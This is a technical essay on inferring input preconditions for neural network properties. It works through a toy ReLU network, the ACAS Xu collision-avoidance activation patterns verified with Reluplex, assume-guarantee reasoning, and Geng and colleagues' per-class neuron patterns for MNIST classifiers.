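# Inferring the input conditions under which a neural network property holds

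## What an inferred precondition is, and what a safety argument needs from it

Precondition inference for neural networks is the search for conditions under which a trained network behaves as its designers want. The designers first state a property of the output, called the postcondition, such as the advice to a pilot being "clear of conflict" or the label on an image being "red light". Hardly any network has such a property on every input, and usually nobody would want it to, since a system that always advised "clear of conflict" would be worthless. A precondition is a condition on the inputs, the network's internal activity or its surroundings that, when true, guarantees the postcondition. Ordinary safety-critical software starts from written requirements, but a network learns from examples and usually has none, so a statement of the form "if this condition holds, the output has that property"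 can serve as a specification written after training.

Much of the work on proving properties of networks starts from a given input condition, whereas inference starts with only the network and the postcondition. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the condition and the postcondition, and searches for an input that meets the condition but breaks the postcondition. It finds such an input (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time without an answer.

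Both jobs are hard, but computing the exact set of good inputs is harder than checking. Checking is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) point out in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. This means that a proposed solution can be confirmed quickly, but finding one may take exponential time. Computing the exact set is #P-hard, according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of such a problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. Practical methods find only part of the answer.

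### A network small enough to solve by hand

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explain their method on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Each is a ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted input sum if that sum is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"):

```
a  = ReLU(x1 - x2)          b  = ReLU(x1 + x2)
c  = ReLU(0.5a - 0.2b)      d  = ReLU(-0.5a + 0.1b)
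y1 = c - d                  y2 = d - c
```

The network chooses the class with the higher score. For the input (1, -1), the neurons take the values a = 2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0, and the scores are 1 and -1, so the network chooses class 1.

Let the postcondition be that class 1 wins, y1 > y2. We can find all the inputs that satisfy it by working backwards. The score y1 exceeds y2 exactly when c exceeds d. Neuron c is on exactly when a > 0.4b. In that case b < 2.5a, so the sum feeding d is negative and d is zero. If a ≤ 0.4b, c is zero and class 1 can at best tie. So class 1 wins exactly when a > 0.4b, which in terms of the inputs means x2 < x1 and x2 < 3x1/7.

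This is the weakest precondition, the condition true of exactly those inputs on which the postcondition holds. The set of these inputs is the preimage of the wanted outputs. On the square where both input coordinates run from -1 to 1, which has area 4, the preimage has area 12/7. It consists of a triangle of area 1 where b is off and a wedge of area 5/7 where b is on.

Nobody can do this by hand for a real network. One popular substitute is the activation pattern, which specifies which of a chosen set of neurons must be on and which must be off, and leaves the others free. For example, the pattern "a on, b off" means x1 - x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. On these inputs, c equals 0.5a, which is positive, and d is zero, so the network outputs class 1. The pattern is therefore a correct precondition, and it covers just the triangle. Both conditions are needed. Without "b off", the pattern would include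 (1, 0.75), which the network assigns to class 2. It would also include (-1, 0), where both scores are zero, if "a on" were dropped instead.

A region that lies wholly inside the preimage, like this triangle, is an under-approximation. Every input in it is good, but it misses some good inputs. Its coverage is the share of the good inputs that it includes, here 1 divided by 12/7, or 7/12. Support is the number or share of sampled inputs that satisfy the condition. If the samples are spread evenly over the square, the support of "a on, b off" is a quarter. A precondition for a rare output can have tiny support and still cover every input that leads to that output.

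| Condition | Area in the square | Part of that area where class 1 wins | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on, b off | 1 | all | 7/12 |
| a on | 2 | 6/7 | 1 |
| c on, d off | 12/7 | all | 1 |
| satisfied by no input | 0 | (none to test) | 0 |

The condition "a on" is not a precondition, because class 2 wins or ties on a seventh of its area. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) states formally that the empty set always qualifies as a precondition, as in the last row, so correctness alone is a very weak requirement.

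The pattern "c on, d off" has the opposite problem. It is correct and covers the whole region, but c is on exactly when class 1 wins (the "d off" part is redundant), so knowing that the pattern holds adds little to knowing the network's answer. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern from a layer too near the output may span every way of reaching that output, which they call "uninteresting". Adding the possible settings of the earlier neurons splits such a pattern into simpler pieces. Here a and b have four on/off settings, only two of which can occur with c on. Those two give back the triangle and the wedge, which have straight edges and are easy to describe. But the number of settings doubles with each earlier neuron, so in a network of useful size the list of pieces soon becomes too long to use.

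### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary comes from program verification. In the logic that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, a triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C terminates, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare's P only has to be sufficient. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, asked for conditions that are also necessary, and called them weakest preconditions. In one of Dijkstra's examples, a program should set m to the larger of x and y. Substituting x for m in this requirement and simplifying gives x ≥ y, so the assignment "m := x" is correct exactly when x ≥ y.

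Dijkstra's rule for two commands in a row is to compute the weakest precondition of the second and use it as the postcondition of the first. The calculation on the small network applied this rule one layer at a time. In ordinary programs, loops are the obstacle, because computing their weakest preconditions is undecidable, as *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) notes. A feed-forward network has no loops, but it has an enormous number of on/off combinations, which Gopinath and colleagues compare to the paths through a program. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats the exact preimage as intractable for this kind of network and bounds it from inside or outside instead. Only the inside bound can serve as a precondition, because a region that encloses the preimage may also contain bad inputs.

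A second approach infers preconditions from runs of the program instead of using algebra. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records the values a program computes and reports properties that held in every observed run, including likely preconditions of procedures. On a Java stack implementation, Daikon reported that no stored element was ever null. This was true of the runs only because the test suite never pushed a null; the code had no such requirement. Daikon filters out patterns that could easily arise by chance, but statistical filtering cannot compensate for kinds of input that were never tested. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues therefore passed the output to a static verifier. With one such tool for Java, over 95% of the properties Daikon proposed were provable.

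Sankaranarayanan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Inference of Likely Data Preconditions over Predicates by Tree Learning*, came closer to what researchers now do with networks. For a C function, they listed simple yes-or-no facts about the inputs, generated test cases for different combinations of those facts, and noted which combinations led to a failure. They then fitted a decision tree, a classifier made of successive yes-or-no tests, to the results. For the string-copying function strcpy, the method recovers the manual's rule that the source string must have a proper terminator and be shorter than the space allocated for the copy. They also explained why preconditions should be easier to learn than Daikon's invariants. Tests can produce examples of both safe and unsafe inputs, but running a program never produces an example of the unreachable states that an invariant has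 to separate from the reachable ones.

Decision trees work the same way on activation patterns, with neurons in place of facts about the inputs, and too small a sample can again produce a wrong rule. Gopinath and colleagues use five inputs to illustrate the learning step on their small network: (0, -1), (1, 0) and (1, -1), where class 1 wins, and (0, 1) and (4, 3), where it does not. The tree learns the rule "a on, b off" from these. Without (4, 3), "a on" alone would separate the remaining four perfectly, so the tree would not need b. The resulting rule would be wrong on a seventh of the area it covers, and a verifier would catch the mistake by finding a counterexample such as (1, 0.75). *Prophecy*, the tool that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) built on this line of work, also learns rules from data and passes them to a verifier, called Marabou. To prove that a rule guarantees one class,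 it uses Marabou to check, for each rival class, whether any input in the rule's region gives the rival a higher score.

Machine learning researchers have developed similar conditions to explain predictions. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains single predictions with if-then rules. In one example, if a film review contains the words "not" and "bad", the model almost always predicts a positive sentiment, whatever the other words are. The method treats the model as a black box. It varies the rest of the input at random and accepts a rule when, with high confidence, the prediction stays the same in at least a set share of the variations (95% in the paper's examples). People who saw such rules predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw other explanations or none. The paper uses "coverage" for the probability that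 a rule applies to a random sample, which is called support above.

Such a rule often has exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used a logical solver to check Anchors' rules on boosted trees, a classifier that adds up the votes of many small decision trees. In a toy data set about animals, the rule for a pit viper was that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A rule that holds without exception needed six conditions, including a tail and zero legs. In the full experiment, more than 99% of the rules failed somewhere in the input space on two of the five data sets, and more than 80% failed on another two.

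This standard is stricter than the one Anchors claimed to meet, because a single counterexample invalidates a rule, even if it combines features that no real case would have. The toad, however, was a real row in the data. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) similarly reports that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and another sampling method were truly sufficient for the prediction.

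### The assume-guarantee rule and three tests

Whether an exception in a thousand matters depends on what people do with the rule. In a safety argument, the precondition of one component becomes a demand on the others. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, give the standard form of the reasoning:

1. Component 1 is safe whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A.
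2. Component 2, which makes up those surroundings, satisfies A.
3. Therefore the two together are safe.

Proving the second line is called discharging the assumption. The rule is sound, meaning that if both premises are true, so is the conclusion. It is also complete, meaning that a suitable A exists whenever the whole system is safe. Completeness is trivial here because A can always be a full description of component 2. The rule saves work only when A is much simpler than component 2.

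Păsăreanu and colleagues apply it to a car that must stop at a red light. Component 1 is the brakes and the vehicle, and conventional methods can show that the car stops within three seconds if it receives the signal "red". Component 2 is the network that produces this signal from camera images. The network does not recognise every red light, so they propose to prove that it keeps the correct label on all images within a certain distance of a known one. The network therefore satisfies component 1's assumption only under a precondition of its own, and whether that precondition holds depends on the camera and the street. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system in the same way, with the controller and vehicle dynamics in one part and the perception network and sensor in the other.

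Three tests for an inferred condition follow from the rule, and I present them in the order a safety engineer would encounter them.

For a safety argument, it must first be possible to check both that the condition is sufficient and that it holds when the system is in use. The argument's opening premise needs a proof of sufficiency, since a rule that holds for 95% of samples supports only a statistical conclusion that depends on how the samples were drawn. Păsăreanu and colleagues stress that their evidence is conditional, and they call for run-time guards that detect inputs outside the proved regions and trigger a fail-safe action. A guard needs a condition it can check during operation. Activation patterns are suitable because the network computes its neurons anyway, but "the runway is dry" is suitable only if the aircraft has a way to measure it.

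A precondition is interpretable if an engineer can read it and relate it to the world. If component 2 is software with a formal model, a program can discharge the assumption and readability matters little. But often the surroundings are weather, traffic or loan applicants, which have no complete model, so somebody has to argue from knowledge of the world that the condition will hold. An engineer can compare "x1 is positive and x2 is negative" with a sensor's data sheet, but has nothing similar to compare with "neuron 12 on, neuron 31 off", however solid the proof behind it. Readability was already a weak point in the older work on programs. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) finds that preconditions inferred from test runs are often unnatural and hard for people to reason about.

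Coverage matters because a condition can be correct and still too narrow to discharge. Suppose a sensor guarantees that x1 is positive and x2 is negative. Every such input lies in the exact safe region of the small network, so the combined system is safe. But the condition "a on, b off" is too narrow to prove this, because the sensor may deliver (0.9, -0.1), where b is on. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe the weakest assumption as safe and permissive: it rules out every environment that would cause a violation and admits all the rest, so a failure to discharge it proves that the system has a fault. A failure to discharge a narrower assumption may mean only that the inference method missed some safe inputs.

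Full coverage is not always worth the effort, however. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu's procedure stops widening the assumption as soon as it is wide enough for the actual component 2. By the same reasoning, a precondition that covers 7/12 of the safe region is enough if the sensor's readings never fall outside the triangle. Even 95% coverage may be too little if the system usually operates in the missing 5%.

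## Activation-pattern preconditions for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. It takes measurements of its own aircraft and of an intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a size that is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, describes replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

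The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The other five are the inputs of that network:

- range, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading
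- the speeds of the two aircraft

The angles are in radians. An intruder at θ = 0 is straight ahead, and one at θ = 3.14 or -3.14 is directly behind. ψ = -3.14 means the intruder is flying in the opposite direction. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and produces a score for each advisory. Unlike the small network in the previous section, it selects the advisory with the lowest score.

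Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot rule out bad advice in situations that were not tested. Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 labeled inputs to look in one of the 45 networks for activation patterns that guarantee a given advisory. The guarantee covers only the network's output. A correct precondition for "clear of conflict" could include situations in which the aircraft should turn, so a domain expert still has to review it.

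### Why some patterns describe convex regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The inputs that satisfy an activation pattern do not always form a convex region. In the small network, "c off" guarantees that class 1 does not win. Both (1, 0.5) and (-1, -0.9) satisfy this pattern, but the point halfway between them, (0, -0.2), turns c on.

Gopinath and colleagues get convex regions by requiring patterns to be closed: if a pattern constrains a neuron, it must also constrain every neuron that feeds into it, directly or through other layers. They call a closed pattern that guarantees the postcondition an input property. The proof that its region is convex goes layer by layer:

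1. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. "On" means that this sum is positive and "off" that it is not, so either state is a single linear inequality.
2. For a neuron in a later layer, the pattern already fixes the state of everything that feeds into it. The neurons that are off contribute zero, and those that are on contribute their own sums, which are linear in the inputs. The later neuron's sum is therefore linear too, and its state adds one more linear inequality.
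3. Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and what remains after any number of such cuts is convex.

In the small network, "a on, b on, c on" is closed. With a and b both on, the sum feeding c is 0.5(x1 - x2) - 0.2(x1 + x2), or 0.3x1 - 0.7x2. The pattern therefore holds where x1 - x2, x1 + x2 and 0.3x1 - 0.7x2 are all positive, which is the wedge, the part of the class 1 region where b is on. The pattern "c off" alone has no such description, because the formula for c changes whenever a or b switches.

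If a pattern fixes every neuron, the network reduces to one linear formula. Any input whose output satisfies the postcondition therefore provides a precondition, which combines the on/off state of every neuron on that input with the postcondition, written as a condition on the inputs. This works for every convex postcondition, including "this advisory has the best score". But the resulting region may contain hardly any inputs besides the original one.

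A layer property constrains neurons in a single hidden layer and leaves the earlier layers free. Its region is a union of convex pieces, one for each on/off setting of the earlier neurons that can occur. A pattern in the fifth layer of an ACAS Xu network has 200 earlier neurons, so there are up to 2^200 settings. The hope is that a later layer groups inputs that look different but affect the decision in the same way, so that a short pattern there can cover many of these pieces.

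### Removing conditions one at a time

The first of the two algorithms finds input properties. It starts from one good input and removes conditions as long as the verifier can prove that the remaining ones are sufficient.

1. Record the state of every neuron on the input, and check that this full pattern guarantees the postcondition. If it does not, add the postcondition as above and stop.
2. Free all the neurons of the last hidden layer and check again. Continue with the layer before it, and so on, until the verifier finds a counterexample. Restore the conditions on the layer where this happened.
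3. Within that layer, free one neuron at a time. Leave it free if the proof still succeeds, and otherwise restore its condition.

On the small network, starting from (1, -1), the full pattern "a on, b off, c on, d off" is sufficient. It remains sufficient after the algorithm frees c and d. Freeing a and b as well leaves no conditions, and (0, 1) is a counterexample, so the algorithm restores both. It then tries to free a and b separately, but both conditions are needed, as the previous section showed. After five calls to the verifier, the result is "a on, b off", which is the triangle.

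The algorithm returns a different result when it starts from (1, 0), where b is on. The full pattern is "a on, b on, c on, d off". Freeing both c and d fails, with (1, 0.75) as a counterexample. Freeing only c fails on (1, 0.5), where both scores are zero. Freeing only d succeeds, so the algorithm returns "a on, b on, c on", which is the wedge.

Together, the two runs recover the whole region where the network predicts class 1. The single condition "c on" describes the same region, but the algorithm cannot find it because a closed pattern that includes c must also include a and b. Requiring closed patterns guarantees that each region is convex, but it makes the rules longer and the regions smaller.

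Gopinath and colleagues call the result minimal, meaning that no smaller closed part of it would suffice. A different starting input may still lead to a much wider region. To be sure of finding the widest region, the algorithm would have to consider a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The greedy method needs at most one call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer, or fewer than sixty calls for ACAS Xu.

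In 2019, even sixty verifier calls took a lot of computation. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, in the worst case, a verifier must check every combination of on and off neurons, which is 2^n cases for n neurons. Reluplex avoids most of them. It ignores the ReLU rule at first, solves the remaining linear problem, and then repairs the neurons whose values break the rule. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only when repeated repairs of that neuron fail. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest, according to *Reluplex*, but some proofs still took many hours. An activation pattern helps because it fixes some of the neurons as on or off in advance.

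### Learning patterns from data

The second algorithm finds layer properties. As in the five-sample example of the previous section, it fits a decision tree to the on/off states of one chosen layer. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. The algorithm discards a path if any sample on it has the wrong output. It calls the verifier only at the end, to check the remaining paths, starting with the one that has the largest support.

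This filter can leave good inputs uncovered, as the same five samples show. Both a and b are on for (1, 0) and (4, 3), but class 1 wins only for (1, 0). No test on a and b can separate the two inputs, so the algorithm discards that path. It keeps "a on, b off", which does not cover the good input (1, 0). A tree fitted to the second hidden layer could have covered it.

When the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm strengthens the pattern by adding every neuron in the layer whose state is the same on all the samples that satisfy the pattern. If the proof still fails, it fixes the entire layer to its state on one of those samples. If that fails too, it discards the pattern.

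Suppose (4, 3) were missing from the data and the tree learned the faulty rule "a on". Three samples satisfy it: (0, -1), (1, 0) and (1, -1). b is on in some of them and off in others, so the first step adds nothing. The result of the second step depends on which sample the algorithm picks. If it picks (1, -1), it obtains the correct rule, "a on, b off". If it picks (1, 0), it obtains "a on, b on", which still has counterexamples, and the rule is lost.

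The first step keeps every supporting sample, by construction, and excludes only unsampled inputs, while the second may exclude nearly all of the samples. Another option is to add the counterexample to the data and refit the tree, but this could take too many calls to the verifier. The 2025 Prophecy tool by Gopinath and colleagues also allows numerical thresholds in place of on and off, and it shrinks the region to a single input if it can prove nothing larger.

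### What the patterns covered

Learning took about 45 seconds per layer. The 25 "layer patterns" that Gopinath and colleagues report are combinations of a layer and an advisory, and together they contain about 45,000 patterns. The largest pattern, in layer 5, is for "clear of conflict" and has a support of 109,417 samples, or 28% of the total.

Large patterns exist mainly for situations in which the aircraft needs no maneuver. The turn advisories split into much smaller groups. For "weak left", layer 5 has 776 patterns with a combined support of 3,742, an average of about five samples each, and the largest has 120.

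The published totals also allow a rough estimate of coverage. Paths through one decision tree never overlap, so their supports can be added. In layer 3, the patterns for "clear of conflict" have a combined support of 249,771, so at least that many samples carry this advisory. The totals for the turns account for at least 62,576 others, which leaves at most 321,645. The large pattern therefore includes between 34% and 44% of the "clear of conflict" samples. (The total printed for this advisory in layer 5 is larger than the whole data set and must be a misprint, so the estimate does not use it.)

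These figures are for the pattern as the tree learned it, which the verifier did not accept. The proof succeeded after two rounds of strengthening and took less than five minutes. By then the pattern constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which makes it close to a full record of the layer's state and hard to call a compact rule.

The strengthened pattern may still apply to many inputs. Its support is unchanged if the 48 neurons have the same state on all 109,417 samples, but it may have fallen a long way if the algorithm had to copy the state of a single sample. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the new support. The best evidence that the region stayed wide comes from one of their later proofs, described below, in which the region contained a sizeable block of the input space.

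They also divided the layer pattern into input properties by adding the states of the earlier neurons to it. Doing this for 5,532 of the supporting samples gave 3,600 distinct properties. They proved all of them in about a minute each, which would take about 60 hours if the proofs were run one after another. Each property covers between one and two samples on average, and together they account for 5% of the original support. These convex regions are easier to handle mathematically than the layer pattern, but they cover far fewer samples.

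Even a large support is weak evidence of a large region, because support counts samples rather than measuring volume. In one of the regions that Gopinath and colleagues tried to verify, the intruder's heading lies within 0.005 radians of opposite. If the 384,221 samples were spread evenly over the range of each input, about 190 would fall in this region. The actual number is 7,618, forty times as many, evidently because many samples have a heading of exactly -3.14. A pattern can gain thousands of samples from such a narrow range of headings while covering almost none of the headings on either side.

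### From patterns to readable ranges

A list of neuron states means nothing to an air-traffic expert, so Gopinath and colleagues convert input properties into boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each input. To keep every point of a box inside the convex region, they require each of the region's linear inequalities to hold when every input is at its least favourable limit, which guarantees that it holds throughout the box. A linear programming solver then chooses the limits that maximise the sum of the widths, within the smallest and largest values among the supporting samples.

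One of the boxes reads:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Range | 31,900 to 37,976 |
| θ | 1.684 to 2.5133 |
| ψ | -2.83 |
| Own speed | 414.3 to 506.86 |
| Intruder's speed | 300 |

All inputs in the box should lead to "clear of conflict". This makes physical sense because the intruder is to the side and behind, flying in nearly the opposite direction, so the two aircraft are moving apart. In another box, the intruder is at a range of only 499, and the advisory is "strong left".

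The box above fixes two of the five inputs at exact values. The small network shows why. The samples that satisfy "a on, b off" are (0, -1) and (1, -1), so the method returns the box in which x1 runs from 0 to 1 and x2 equals -1. This box is a line segment with no area, inside a triangle of area 1. Allowing the limits to reach the edges of the square would not help, because the sum of the widths is greatest for a box with zero height along the bottom edge.

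Gopinath and colleagues list 20 further boxes for ACAS Xu. In 16 of them ψ is exactly -3.14, and in the other four it varies by 0.01. A real intruder's heading would almost never match these values, so the boxes are readable, but as preconditions they cover almost no situations that arise in flight. The convex regions around them are probably wider, but they are harder to read.

A second way to make a pattern readable is to take one sample and drop as many of its input values as possible while the verifier can still prove that the remaining values guarantee the pattern. For a "clear of conflict" pattern in layer 2, the sample's range, θ and ψ were enough, whatever the two speeds. The sample had θ = -3.14 and ψ = -2.83, meaning that the intruder was directly behind and flying away, so no combination of speeds could bring the two aircraft together.

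Domain experts confirmed that this property is valid and new, and they also validated properties that emerged from the boxes. Their agreement shows that the advice is right, which the proof does not, but it does not replace the proof. Some boxes came from high-support patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours, and the only evidence for those is the experts' judgement and the samples.

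### Patterns as intermediate steps in a proof

Layer patterns can be useful in proofs even if nobody reads them. To prove that every input in some region A leads to "clear of conflict", one can choose a layer pattern M and split the proof into two steps. The first step shows that every input in A satisfies M, and the second shows that every input that satisfies M leads to "clear of conflict". The first step involves only the part of the network up to M's layer, and the second can be reused to prove the same advisory for other regions. Logicians call an intermediate condition like M an interpolant, and Dijkstra's rule for two commands in a row uses one in the same way.

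Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three regions, each with "clear of conflict" as the expected advisory:

1. The intruder is at a range of 36,000 to 60,760, with θ between 0.7 and 3.14, and flies in almost exactly the opposite direction. Both aircraft are fairly fast.
2. The range is 12,000 to 62,000 and the intruder is anywhere except within 0.7 radians of straight ahead. It again flies in the opposite direction, and the speeds can take any value.
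3. The range is above 55,947, the angles can take any value, the aircraft itself is near its top speed and the intruder is very slow.

For each region they looked for the pattern that included the most samples, and each time it was the large one in layer 5.

| Region | Samples in the region that satisfy the pattern | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof using patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
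| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | no answer after 12 hours | 1 hour for the covered part; longest job for the rest 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes for the covered part; longest job for the rest 1 hour 30 minutes |

Region 1 is the clear success. Proving that the strengthened pattern guarantees the advisory took five minutes, and proving that the whole region satisfies the pattern took two. The second proof is also the evidence mentioned earlier that the pattern is wide, since it shows that all 48 conditions hold at every point of region 1, including those between the samples. A second region inside the pattern would need only a new proof that it satisfies the pattern.

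The two-step rule does not apply to regions 2 and 3, because many of the samples there do not satisfy the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues instead used the pattern to divide up the proof. For the samples that satisfied it, they recorded the states of all neurons up to layer 5 and proved the advisory separately for each combination of states within the region. They then computed boxes for these combinations, cut the rest of the region into pieces and proved the advisory directly on each piece.

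The last two columns of the table are therefore not directly comparable. The jobs ran in parallel, so the times measure how long the slowest job took, not the total computation. Splitting a region can speed up a proof even without patterns, and there is no test of splitting alone. The result for region 2 is still an improvement, since the direct attempt had produced no answer, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the patterns.

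### Verifiers since Reluplex

All these times come from a period when proofs about ACAS Xu were slow. One of the ten properties in *Reluplex* is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took 394,517 seconds, about 110 hours, to prove this for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four.

The same ten properties are now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of a property and a network, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Most took a few seconds, and one of the slower cases took 13 to 18 seconds, depending on the tool. All three tools ran on machines with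 graphics processors, so some of the improvement is due to hardware.

Regions 1 to 3 are not in the benchmark, but they concern the same kind of network and similar questions. On a network of this size, using an intermediate pattern to save 24 minutes is probably no longer worthwhile, but searching for preconditions becomes far more practical. At a few seconds per call, greedy relaxation on an ACAS Xu network would take minutes, so an engineer could run it from thousands of starting inputs and keep the widest results. Larger networks are still difficult. The best tool in the competition solved 38 of 60 deliberately hard image-classification problems.

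The tools are faster now, but there is still some doubt about their proofs. The Reluplex tool computes with rounded numbers, and *Reluplex* states that the tool's checks on the rounding error increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct answer. On the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark, the organisers penalised three other tools for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem that affects even correct tools. Many of them reason about exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounding, so an input very close to a boundary can change sides depending on the software that runs the network. A precondition for use on an aircraft would need a small margin at its edges, or a proof about the rounded arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

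## Activation-pattern preconditions for image classifiers

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, each with a name and a unit, while image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel. People train networks to recognise digits because nobody can write down which combinations of 784 numbers show a 5.

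Most work on verifying image classifiers avoids this problem by starting from known images. The researcher picks an image, lets each pixel change by at most a small amount ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and uses a verifier to try to prove that the label stays the same. The images within this distance form a ball of radius ε. If the proof succeeds, the ball is a correct precondition, and it is easy to understand because every image in it looks almost exactly like the original.

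Across MNIST, the balls around training images cover none of the test images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, give the example of a handwritten 1 from the test set. The closest training image differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel, but changes of at most 0.2 per pixel are enough to make the network label that training image 8. No verifier can therefore prove that the label stays the same throughout a ball of radius 0.2 around the training image, and no smaller ball comes near the test image.

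### One pattern for each class

Geng and colleagues look for similarity inside the network instead. Two handwritten 1s can differ widely in their pixels and still put most neurons in the same state. For each class, they build a single pattern out of the neurons that behave consistently, in any of the hidden layers:

1. Run all the training images of the class through the network and record, for each neuron, the share of images on which it is on.
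2. If this share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 - δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off.
3. Leave every other neuron free.

They call δ the relaxing factor, but lowering it makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons then count as consistent. One of their examples is a network with six hidden neurons that sorts 20 points into two classes. The ten points of one class produce three combinations of states:

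| Points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |

With δ = 1, the pattern is "2 on, 3 off, 4 off, 5 on", and all ten points satisfy it. With δ = 0.8, neuron 1 (on for eight points) and neuron 6 (off for nine) join the pattern. Each of the new conditions holds for at least 80% of the points, but only seven points satisfy both. In a pattern with hundreds of neurons, such exceptions add up quickly. The counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images, added up over the ten digits, are:

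| δ | Images that satisfy their own digit's pattern | Times an image satisfies another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

These are only counts, so a verifier has to establish whether a pattern guarantees its label. Geng and colleagues first check a simpler property they call non-ambiguity, which means that no input satisfies the patterns of two different classes. This clearly holds if one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires the same neuron to be off. Otherwise the verifier, Marabou, searches for an input that satisfies both patterns.

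At δ = 1.00, they could construct an input matching both patterns for every pair of digits. The network gives each input only one label, so if two patterns share an input, at least one of them fails to guarantee its digit. Since every pair overlaps, at most one of the ten patterns can be a correct precondition. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no two patterns overlap. Correct preconditions must meet this requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove that the patterns are correct. The pattern for 3 might share no input with the pattern for 8 and still include images that the network labels 8.

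Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that no image satisfying the pattern for 1 is classified as any of the other nine digits. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), while the balls covered none. With δ = 1.00, the pattern would cover 99%, but for four of the other digits Marabou found counterexamples within 0.2 of a known image.

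Geng and colleagues suggest that the proved pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit, but it defines the network's behaviour rather than the digit itself. Most possible 784-pixel images look like noise, and the proof guarantees that the network will label any of them 1 if it satisfies the pattern. The guarantee can also conflict with human labels. Geng and colleagues show several test images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their label, including one labelled 7 that follows a pattern for 1, and argue that the human labels are wrong in these cases.

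If a pattern covers too many images to verify on its own, the verifier can check only those that also lie in a ball around a known image. Geng and colleagues tried this on seven MNIST images from a verification competition, each with a known counterexample nearby. Using the patterns for δ = 0.99, they verified all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. The counterexamples fall outside the patterns, so a run-time guard that checks the neurons would reject them. But the guard would also have to check that a new image is close to the known one, which brings back the coverage problem.

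Only this local kind of proof is available for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each. The images vary so much that no pattern exists at δ = 1.00. With δ = 0.90 and a radius of 0.12, the proof succeeded for three of seven photographs, and Marabou found counterexamples for the other four. Each proof rules out only one of the nine other classes.

### Removing unnecessary neurons

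At δ = 0.99, a pattern constrains every neuron that is consistent on the training images, whether or not the neuron matters for the label. Each unnecessary condition shrinks the region the pattern covers. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore look for patterns from which no condition can be dropped.

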